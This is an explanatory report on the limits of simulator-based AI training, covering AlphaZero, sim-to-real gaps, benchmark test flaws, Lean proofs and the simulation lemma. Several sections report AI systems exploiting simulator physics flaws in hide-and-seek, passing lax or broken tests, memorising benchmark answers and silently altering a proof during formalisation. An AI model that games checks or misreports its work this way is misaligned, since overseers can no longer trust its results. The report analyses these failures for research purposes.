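# The limits of simulators for training AI in general reasoning and physical skills

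## What a simulator is and why its limits are disputed

A simulator is a program that computes the results of an action, so that an AI system can practise without acting in the real world. Flight simulators do the same for pilots. Simulators are even more attractive for AI because they can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once, and a simulated crash does no damage. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. It is much harder to say whether simulated practice can do anything similar for general reasoning, physical work or dealing with people, partly because people mean different things by a good simulator.

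### Learning to push a box

A robot arm has to move a wooden box half a metre across a table to a painted mark, and an attempt succeeds if the box stops within 5 centimetres of the mark. On a real table, somebody would have to put the box back after every attempt, so engineers write a program to simulate the attempts instead. From the positions of the arm and the box and the command to the arm, the program calculates where both will be a hundredth of a second later.

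The *state* is everything the program tracks at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the box and arm. An *action* is a command to the arm. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose actions from what it observes. It may observe less than the full state, since a camera shows where the box is but not what it weighs. The *reward* is a number that scores what just happened, say 1 when the box comes to rest near the mark and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for every second that passes. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the starting state to the end.

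*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on such rollouts. At first the policy acts almost at random. The arm misses the box, or sweeps it off the table, and now and then leaves it near the mark by luck. After each batch of attempts the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the actions which led to higher reward become more likely, and then the next batch starts. In symbols, the algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

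$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over the rollouts that $\pi$ produces. Nothing in the formula refers to a real table. The average depends on whatever process supplies the next state, and during training that process is the simulator.

Training also requires a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. An automatic check that does this is called a *verifier*. For the box, the verifier is one line of code that compares a distance with 5 centimetres. A simulator, together with tasks and a way of scoring them, makes up an *environment*. The distinction between simulator and environment matters because a mistake in the scoring code can train the arm to do the wrong thing, even if the simulator models the table accurately.

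Now suppose the policy discovers that the fastest method is to give the box one hard shove and let it slide. By the textbook law of friction, a box that leaves the hand at speed $v$ slides a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how strongly the two surfaces resist sliding. The engineers have set $\mu$ to 0.30. The policy settles on a shove of about 1.7 metres per second, which carries the box 50 centimetres every time. On the real table $\mu$ happens to be 0.25. The same shove carries the box 60 centimetres, and a policy with a perfect record in the simulator fails at every real attempt.

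*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the real setting, for the actions that matter to the task. The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance that a policy trained in a simulator loses when it is used in the real setting. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) uses "sim-to-real gap" for the mismatch itself, which this report calls a lack of fidelity. The box example shows why two terms are better than one. The shoving policy relies on the simulator's wrong value of $\mu$, but a policy that keeps its hand on the box and lets go at a tenth of a metre per second loses almost no performance with the same wrong value, since at that speed the box slides about 2 millimetres on either surface.

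To find out how good a simulator is, you have to compare it with the real thing. Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, recommends rebuilding a real road scene inside the simulator, with the same vehicles, weather and light, and then measuring how far the car's path differs between the two. Waabi is a vendor, but the same procedure would work for the box. You could shove it fifty times on the table, repeat the same shoves in the program, and compare the results. Waymo (2021), which runs driverless taxis, likewise wrote that building and checking a representative simulated world takes a lot of high-quality data from the real one.

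*Domain randomisation* is a common remedy for low fidelity that does not require accurate numbers. It means training across many simulators with varied properties, so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. If the program draws a new $\mu$ between 0.2 and 0.4 for each rollout, no single shove works any longer, and the slow push becomes the better policy. Liu and David distinguish varying the look of a scene (lighting, textures, backgrounds) from varying its physics (masses, frictions, contact forces). Both aim for *transfer*, which is success on tasks or in settings that the system did not practise. The real table is one such setting, and a carpet or a round tin would be a harder test.

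Randomisation covers only what the engineers thought to vary. An *unknown property* is a fact about the real setting that the simulator's builders do not know. It can be a value, such as the friction of a particular table, a starting condition, such as a lead weight in one corner of the box, or a mechanism, such as a varnish that turns tacky on humid days. An engineer who does not know about the varnish has no reason to add a setting for it to the simulator.

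### Datasets, benchmarks, emulators and world models

Unlike a fixed dataset, a simulator can respond when the learner does something new. VentureBeat, in an interview with the self-driving researcher Raquel Urtasun, lists "log replay", which plays back sensor data that a car recorded earlier, among the industry's types of simulator. On the definition used here, replay alone is a dataset, because if the system under training brakes where the recorded driver did not, the recording cannot show what the car behind would have done. A simulator can, however, produce a dataset. Every run leaves what Liu and David call a simulation trace, a record of how the simulated system behaved over time, and those traces can serve as training data.

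A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure systems. Many benchmarks contain no simulator, only questions and an answer key. One laboratory can train systems in the same environment that another uses as a benchmark, which makes it easy to mistake a rising score on practised tasks for transfer to new ones.

An emulator is an exact copy of another program, such as software that lets a modern computer run an old console's games. (Climate scientists use the word for a fast statistical approximation to a slow model, which is nearly the opposite.) Whether an emulator is perfectly faithful has a definite answer, because the original is itself a list of instructions. Chess is similar in that its rules are the whole game, so a program that applies them correctly leaves nothing out. This is also why *self-play*, in which a system trains against copies of itself, is so effective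 in chess, since the program provides both the board and the opponent.

A world model is a simulator learned from recordings instead of written from known rules. Unlike the recordings, it can predict an outcome for any action, including actions that nobody recorded. It is an open question in each case how far to trust those predictions, and they deserve the least trust where the recordings are sparse. Simulating skills such as selling, teaching or negotiating also requires simulating people. A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model, that plays the person a system is meant to deal with.

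### The three claims

Sceptics of simulated practice tend to conflate three logically separate claims. In the first claim, "general reasoning" means working out answers, plans and decisions in any subject, including those where nobody has prepared a way to check the results.

1. **Reasoning.** There is no program, and nobody knows how to write one, that computes for general reasoning what follows from each step and whether the result is right, as the rules of chess do for every move and every finished game.
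2. **Cost.** For most tasks that involve physical matter or human minds, a simulator with enough fidelity for skills to carry over takes so much computation and real-world measurement that practice in it loses much of the cheapness it has in games.
3. **Unknown facts.** Practice in a simulator, however long, cannot reveal a fact about the real setting that is neither in the rules its builders wrote, nor a consequence of those rules, nor in the recordings from which it learned.

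A simulator can contain some things that nobody knows, so the claim about unknown facts is worded more carefully than the slogan that simulators cannot. Self-play can find chess strategies that no person has seen, because those strategies follow from the rules. A world model may likewise pick up a regularity in its recordings that no human has noticed. Domain randomisation might include the true value of an unknown quantity by luck, though nothing inside the simulator would mark it as the true one.

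The claims also differ in what could overturn them. Cheaper computers and better world models could weaken the claim about cost. The claim about reasoning could be true but matter little if practice on tasks with verifiers transfers to tasks without them. No advance in computing would overturn the claim about unknown facts. The dispute there is over how many valuable problems depend on such facts and how quickly experiments could supply them.

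### Who holds which view

The oldest of the three most relevant texts is *Thinkism*, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly published on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. It disputes the Singularity, the prediction that machines smarter than people will improve themselves and then solve the remaining technical problems in quick succession. Kelly thought such machines were likely, but he rejected "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone could produce these results. He also expected simulations of cells and atoms, but held that testing them would still take calendar time. His position is closest to the claim about unknown facts.

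In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 17 July, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) asked which training environments would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the intellectual range of a person. He contrasted an "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments would produce AGI, with a "hard paths" hypothesis, that few would, and argued for the second. This differs slightly from the claim about reasoning, because a suitable environment could be rare but possible in principle. It is still the closest argument to that claim in the early literature, and it shifts attention from a simulator's accuracy to what a system has reason to learn in it.

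In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepted that simulators help with simple mechanical tasks and that Waymo gets real value from its own. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Lee argued that accurate simulation depends on large amounts of real-world data, which commits him to versions of both the cost claim and the claim about unknown facts. The essay almost certainly dates from the last week of December 2023, because it mentions what Lee wrote "last week" about Waymo's crash record. He evidently meant Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*, which covered figures that Waymo had released on a Wednesday. The study behind those figures, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*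 (2023), went online on Wednesday 20 December.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made the most extreme version of the claim about how much computation simulation needs, saying, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." The podcaster Liron Shapira took him to mean that this puts superintelligence out of reach. Shapira rejects that inference in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, because he sees intelligence as the ability to hit small, valuable targets in enormous spaces of possibilities and does not think it should be analysed in terms of statistical models and simulation.

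Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed are sceptics of a different kind. They do not object to learning by trial and error, but in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want systems that keep learning from their own experience.

Lee disputes the hope that enough simulated practice could carry AI far beyond people in most fields, as it did in chess. One of his readers, Isaac King, had stated that hope clearly. King wrote that the real world "follows a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'", so one could simulate it and train a neural network on the results. The two sides may be closer than this suggests. In a reply to Lee's essay on Understanding AI, a commenter who appears to be King grants that even a superintelligence would need outside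 data for its simulations. The commenter expects those simulations to be more accurate and efficient than human ones, and says the disagreement is over how much better they would be and how much power over the world that would bring.

Patel (2026) offers a more recent version of the hope that does not require a copy of the world. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a podcast episode of 24 November, he expects superintelligence by 2030, with AI research itself playing the role that chess once did. He argues that machines can check the results of much of that research, and that better learning methods found there would improve AI systems generally. He concedes that current systems are still worse than people at almost everything. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly dismisses the argument that better training environments will push progress above its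 existing trend, but stresses that the trend is already fast. The objection to Patel that bears most directly on simulators came from Cindy Wu, in a post on X that he discusses in the episode. She wrote that before a system can improve on a metric, somebody has to define one that it cannot game, and she thinks building the data and environments for this is most of the work of making AGI.

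## Why board games, programs and formal proofs can be practised without loss

Much of the hope for simulated practice is based on AlphaZero, so it matters how AlphaZero learned and which features of chess and Go its method relied on.

### How AlphaZero learned

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave a program the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games to copy. The program uses a neural network that takes a position $s$ and returns two guesses. The first is a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, one for each possible move, which are higher for moves that look more promising. The second is a number $v$ between −1 and 1, the expected result of the game. The network's settings are random at first, so both guesses are worthless. Training improves the guesses by repeating four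 steps.

1. The network proposes moves. It supplies $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ for the position on the board.
2. Search improves on the proposal. The program follows 800 lines of play from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. The rules supply each new position. Where a line stops, the network estimates the value, or the rules give the actual result if the game is over. Better moves attract more visits, and the shares of visits make up a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
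3. The game's result labels the positions. The program draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays it, and does the same for the other side until the game ends. The result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it becomes a label on every position in the game.
4. The network retrains on the labelled positions. The training algorithm adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to reduce

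$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ falls as the predicted result approaches the real one, and $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ falls as the network's proposals approach the search's choices. The remaining term discourages extreme parameter values.

The rules of the game supply new information, so the network can improve by learning from a search that relies on the network itself. Suppose a clumsy early game happens to reach a position where checkmate is available. The search tries the mating move, the move wins under the rules, and the network learns to rate the position highly. In later games the search only has to find a position that the network already rates as won, rather than the mate itself. In this way, knowledge spreads backwards from the ends of games towards the openings.

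AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, or about 1,360 games a second. Shogi took 12 hours and 24 million games, and Go took 34 hours and 21 million. About 5,000 specialised chips generated the games while 64 newer ones trained the network. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, beat the shogi champion Elmo 90 to 8 with two draws, and beat its own predecessor at Go 60 to 40. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises the peer-reviewed results, which rest on a longer test. The program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. In the peer-reviewed version, training for Go took 13 days.

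### The conditions for practice without loss

If you take away one feature of chess at a time, the loop breaks in a different place each time. That yields five conditions.

1. *Exact and complete rules.* The program uses the rules to play its games and again inside every search. If its version of chess let rooks jump over pawns, it would learn to rely on the jump, and its best moves would be illegal in a tournament.
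2. *A certain verdict.* Every label $z$ comes from the final position. Purely random scoring errors would do limited harm. If the scorer swapped wins and losses with probability $q$, whatever the position, the average label would shrink from $\mathbb{E}[z]$ to $(1-2q)\,\mathbb{E}[z]$, and for $q$ below one half the better positions would still come out ahead. An error that depends on how the policy plays is much worse, because more practice does not average it out and training steers towards it.
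3. *Instant reset.* A new game can start at once, and the search returns to the same position 800 times before each move. A robot arm cannot take back a shove.
4. *Cheap parallel runs.* At an hour a game, one player would need about 5,000 years without a break to play 44 million games.
5. *An opponent that improves with the learner.* If the learner wins with probability $w$, the variance of a win-or-lose result is proportional to $w(1-w)$, which is largest at one half and zero when the result is certain. A beginner that faces Stockfish loses every game and never finds out which of its moves were less bad. A copy of itself keeps $w$ near one half at every level of skill.

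Practice in these domains loses nothing because the rules are exact and the results are judged correctly. Lee, in his older essay for Understanding AI, observed that a computer that wins at chess wins the real game, even though its board is digital. There is no sim-to-real gap because there is no separate real setting for the policy to move to. Resets, parallel runs and a well-matched opponent affect how much the policy learns per hour or per dollar (Dwarkesh Patel calls a task's suitability for this kind of repetition its "grindability"). Without them, practice would be slow, perhaps hopelessly slow, but whatever the policy learned would still hold in real games.

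None of this makes skill in one game transfer to another. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Poker helps test whether the list is complete. Chess and Go are games of "perfect information", which VentureBeat defines as games where every decision can take account of all earlier events. Lee considered this somewhat important because it lets a program look many moves ahead. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so AlphaZero's search, which starts from a known position, would need changes to work for poker. But the rules of poker are complete, so a simulator can shuffle the deck, show each copy of the learner only its own hand, and determine the winner with certainty.

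Even bluffing partly follows from the rules. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player who has either the best hand or nothing bets another 100. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance at 200. If more than a third of such bets are bluffs, the opponent should always call. If fewer are, the opponent should always fold. Against a perfect opponent, then, exactly a third should be bluffs, and a program can approach that fraction through self-play, without data from human play. Libratus, a program whose core strategy came from self-play, beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017. AlphaZero's search therefore requires perfect information, but practising without loss does not. A program can't learn a particular person's habits from the rules, though, and those habits matter more in games that depend on human partners.

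### Programs and their tests

An AI's code can run on the same software in training as in use. The programming language's definition fixes what each instruction does, engineers can restore the files after every attempt, and thousands of copies can run side by side. In a newer essay for Understanding AI, Lee says coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, changed programming so quickly over the previous 18 months because this sim-to-real gap is very small. Programming has no opponent, so developers need a supply of tasks of the right difficulty instead.

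The weak point in practising programming is judging whether the code is correct. This is usually done with tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. If a function should sort any list but the tests try only three, code that stores the sorted versions of those three lists and returns them will pass, even if the computer is simulated exactly.

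OpenAI's audits of two well-known benchmarks give a rough idea of how often such tests go wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a reported fault in a public software project, and a model passes a task if its repair passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the full set. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks, so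 the models had seen those tasks in training.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, while others were too lax and accepted incomplete repairs, a problem the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That category is narrower because it excludes tasks whose only fault is lax tests.

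The best score on those 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the audit makes this rise hard to interpret. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 are broken, which is the lower count, it passed at least 56. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the original repair, or writing a partial repair that a lax test accepts. Much of the rise is probably real progress, but it is impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

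SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are benchmarks, but tests of the same kind can also supply the reward in training. Overly strict tests withhold reward from good work, which mostly wastes practice. Overly lax tests are more dangerous, because they reward unfinished work and the policy can learn to exploit them.

### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write both a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. For a system in training, the state is the set of available facts and remaining goals, an action is the next line of the proof, and an attempt succeeds when no goals remain. To reset, the system deletes some lines. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely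 on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's kind of reinforcement learning to about 80 million statements in Lean, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth. When a problem is hard, AlphaProof first generates millions of similar ones and practises on them, which serves much the same purpose as playing an opponent of equal strength.

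A model can have access to an exact verifier and still use it poorly. For *LEAP* (2026), experts translated 60 olympiad-level problems into Lean by hand. Given 128 attempts at each problem, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 20% of the basic ones and 3.3% of the advanced ones. It did much better when it could write its proofs in ordinary language.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof after running it through several independent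 checkers. This is strong evidence that a checker's verdict remains usable when a proof is too long for anyone to read. It is weaker evidence about the value of practising in Lean, because Claude also learned from much else.

The kernel establishes only that a proof proves the statement in the code. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number $N$ there is a prime $p$ larger than $N$ such that $p+2$ is also prime. If the person typing it leaves out "larger than $N$", the pair 3 and 5 proves the statement, and the kernel accepts the proof. The software company noze calls the result of such a slip "a theorem that is true and off target" in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. For the Riemann Hypothesis, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched the definition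 already in Mathlib. People still have to judge whether a definition means what mathematicians intend, but that takes far less work than reading 17 million lines.

In training, a misstated theorem probably does less harm than a lax software test. The proof is still valid, so the policy has practised correct reasoning, though perhaps on a statement that was too easy. A misstatement matters much more when someone announces that a famous problem has been solved.

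Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true claim about $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ with a bad proof, which factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model quietly used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. The three researchers also found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof needs four extra derivatives to bound a quantity, while the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI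 considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If Lean supplies the only reward, a system can become excellent at formal proofs while the explanations it writes for people go unchecked.

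## How errors in a simulator become errors in behaviour

A chess program practises on the exact rules of chess, but engineers don't have exact rules for how objects move on a table top. One wrong value for friction was enough to ruin the policy that pushed the box. A theorem called the simulation lemma sets an upper limit on how much damage such errors can do, but the limit rises with the length of the task, so it offers little reassurance for long tasks.

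### The simulation lemma

Suppose a robot earns one point for every second it holds a cup. In the simulator, its grip never slips. In reality, its grip slips with a probability of 0.005 each second, and the cup breaks if it does. For the next second, the simulator's probabilities are 1 (still holding) and 0 (dropped), while the true probabilities are 0.995 and 0.005. Each is off by 0.005, so the total absolute difference, $\varepsilon$, is 0.01.

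A policy's *value* is the total reward it collects on average. Later rewards usually count for less, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. If no step pays more than $R$, no policy can collect more than

$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $R = 1$, that is 10 points at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor therefore roughly measures a task's length, since about ten steps matter at 0.9 and about a hundred at 0.99.

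The original lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who limited the error in each transition probability separately. Later researchers switched to the total error in each state, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the result in that form. Suppose that the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and $R$, and that in every state the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Then a policy's value in the simulator, $\hat V$, differs from its real value, $V$, by at most

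$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof is short. The value of a state $s$ is the reward there plus the discounted average value of whatever state $s'$ comes next. Write $P$ for the real probabilities and $\hat P$ for the simulator's:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\hat V(s').$$

Subtract one equation from the other. The rewards cancel, and a little rearranging gives

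$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s') - \hat P(s')\big)V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

The sum containing $P - \hat P$ is the cost of getting the odds wrong for one step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so a total difference of $\varepsilon$ means that the simulator has moved $\varepsilon/2$ of probability from some states to others. At worst it has moved that probability between a state worth $R/(1-\gamma)$ and a state worth nothing, which costs $\varepsilon R / 2(1-\gamma)$. The sum containing $V - \hat V$ is the misjudgement that remains from the next step onwards. If $D$ is the largest misjudgement in any state, this sum cannot exceed $D$. So

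$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 0.45 points out of a possible 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 49.5 points out of a possible 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but the longer task raises the possible misjudgement from 4.5% of the maximum to 49.5%.

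### Why long tasks suffer more

In a task with a fixed number of steps $H$ and no discounting, the simulated attempt has about $H$ chances to take a wrong turn. Each wrong turn can spoil every later step, which is half the task on average, so the possible damage grows with the square of the task's length. By Lobel and Parr's formula for this case, $\varepsilon H(H-1)/4$ with rewards of at most 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 can lead to an error of about 0.2 points in a task of 10 steps and 25 points in a task of 100.

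Kearns and Singh drew a fairly optimistic conclusion from their own version. They showed that when a learner builds a model of an unknown environment by trial and error, the number of trials it needs grows less than exponentially with the length of the task. Even so, in their formula for tasks scored by average reward, doubling the length multiplies the number of times the learner should try each action in each state by 16. That many trials are enough to guarantee accuracy, though fewer may be enough in practice.

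The lemma also overstates the worst case. As Lobel and Parr point out, the usual proof charges for $\varepsilon/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, as though the same attempt could go wrong again after it had already gone wrong. At $\gamma = 0.999$ this gives a possible misjudgement of 4,995 points on a task where nobody can score more than 1,000. They track instead how much probability the real and simulated futures still share. After $t$ steps the shared part is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$, and this leads to a bound that no one can improve:

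$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the true worst case is 0.43 points out of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 33 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The cup example reaches this limit. In the simulator, the policy that just keeps holding the cup is worth 100 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, but on the real robot it is worth 67. Now suppose the cup is made of steel, and the robot can pick it up again in the next second. The cup slips just as often and the simulator's error about slips is the same, but the policy's real value is now 99.5. Almost all of the loss came from the breakage being permanent. A small $\varepsilon$ is therefore worrying mainly in long tasks where mistakes are permanent, and in many long tasks they can be undone.

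The lemma bounds how much one policy's performance can differ between the simulator and the real robot. During training, an engineer wants to know how much worse the policy chosen in the simulator is than the best policy for the real robot. That loss can be up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one, each by as much as the bound.

### How training selects errors

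Training compares an enormous number of policies and keeps whichever scores highest, which favours policies whose scores are too high by mistake. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where a firm might rank its projects by estimated value. In one of their examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high.

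The excess grows slowly with the number of options. It is about 2.5 standard deviations for the best of a hundred, 3.2 for the best of a thousand and 4.9 for the best of a million. Suppose a million policies are really worth 50 points each, and the simulator's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5. The policy with the highest score will score about 62 but still be worth 50. The engineers get less than they expected, but they lose nothing by choosing it, because every other policy is also worth 50. Now add one policy that is really worth 60 and that the simulator scores correctly. The engineers will still choose the policy that scored 62, and will lose 10 real points by doing so.

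This calculation makes two assumptions that make its result more pessimistic. The first is that the million policies are equally good. In their 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, because the choice then depends more on those values. The second is that the errors are independent, but a million slightly different shoves of the same box all share the same wrong friction, so their errors are correlated.

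Shared errors create a different problem because most training algorithms adjust one policy in whatever direction raises its score, rather than picking the best of many random policies. If a harder shove scores slightly better only because the simulator's friction is wrong, the next adjustment makes the shove harder still. An isolated error that raises the score is difficult to find this way, but an error that varies smoothly is easier to find because each small adjustment can raise the score further.

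A policy also affects which of the simulator's errors it encounters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma in which the model's error is averaged over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so errors in other states don't count. This helps a fixed policy that stays in familiar states, but training can lead the policy into states where the simulator is wrong. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), Dann, Mansour and Mohri warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly.

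In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, teams of simulated agents played in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock boxes together into a shelter. After many millions of games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. In other games, hiders exploited flaws in the contact physics to force the ramps out of the play area. These tricks won games, and the reward did not distinguish them from the intended tactics.

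A policy can also depend on a simulator's quirks in ways that are harder to spot in a replay. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide four-legged robots through scanned buildings in one simulator, Habitat, and then tested them in another, iGibson. For the A1 robot, a policy trained with full physics reached its goal in 49.8% of attempts in Habitat and 22.3% in iGibson. The policy had come to depend on details that differed between the two simulators, even though both use the same physics engine.

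Dann and colleagues propose to turn the selection of errors to good use. Engineers usually fit a world model to recordings by making its average prediction error as small as possible. Dann and colleagues would choose the model $\hat M$ of the real setting $M$ by solving

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \big|.$$

One algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$ whose value the model misjudges most, another corrects the model on that policy, and the two alternate. The search for the worst policy is provably an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the size of the model's error there, so the same kind of training that exploits errors can also be used to find them. In experiments, the method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the task, and policies trained only in the model then performed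 almost as well as possible in the target setting. The test was a controlled two-dimensional scenario, much simpler than controlling a robot hand. Because the formula also contains $V_\pi(M)$, someone still has to collect real data on the policies that look suspicious.

### When a cruder simulator is better

Training in a more detailed simulator can make a policy work worse on a real robot, as Truong and colleagues found. Their robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and a sensor that tracked its own movement. The detailed simulator computed the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The crude one did not simulate leg movement. Once a second, it moved the robot's body directly to wherever the policy had told it to go, unless something was in the way.

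On Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, the policy trained in the crude simulator succeeded in all five test runs through an office lobby. Policies trained in the detailed simulator succeeded in 20 to 60% of the same runs. Five runs is a very small sample, but tests in simulation over 1,100 attempts per condition also favoured the crude simulator. Its policies often did better even when the test used the detailed physics.

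Speed is part of the explanation, because the crude simulator produced ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The rest has to do with the leg movements, which the crude simulator left out. On the real Spot, Boston Dynamics' own software turns a command such as "half a metre per second forward" into movements of the legs. Truong and colleagues could not see inside that software, so their detailed simulator used a different controller to compute the leg movements. Much of its extra physics therefore described a way of walking that the real robot didn't use. They call the crude simulator "lower fidelity", but it may well have been more accurate for the commands that the policy actually gave, because its assumption that the robot ends up roughly where it is sent was close to the truth.

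Dann and colleagues use a thought experiment to make the same point, that a simulator can only be judged for a particular task. A room contains a television showing static, and a simulator reproduces everything in the room except the static. By any measure that compares what a camera would see, the simulator is a bad copy, since the static is most of what changes from moment to moment. For a robot whose reward has nothing to do with the television, the simulator is perfect, because every policy has the same value in it as in the room. For the task of noticing when the television loses its signal, the simulator would be useless.

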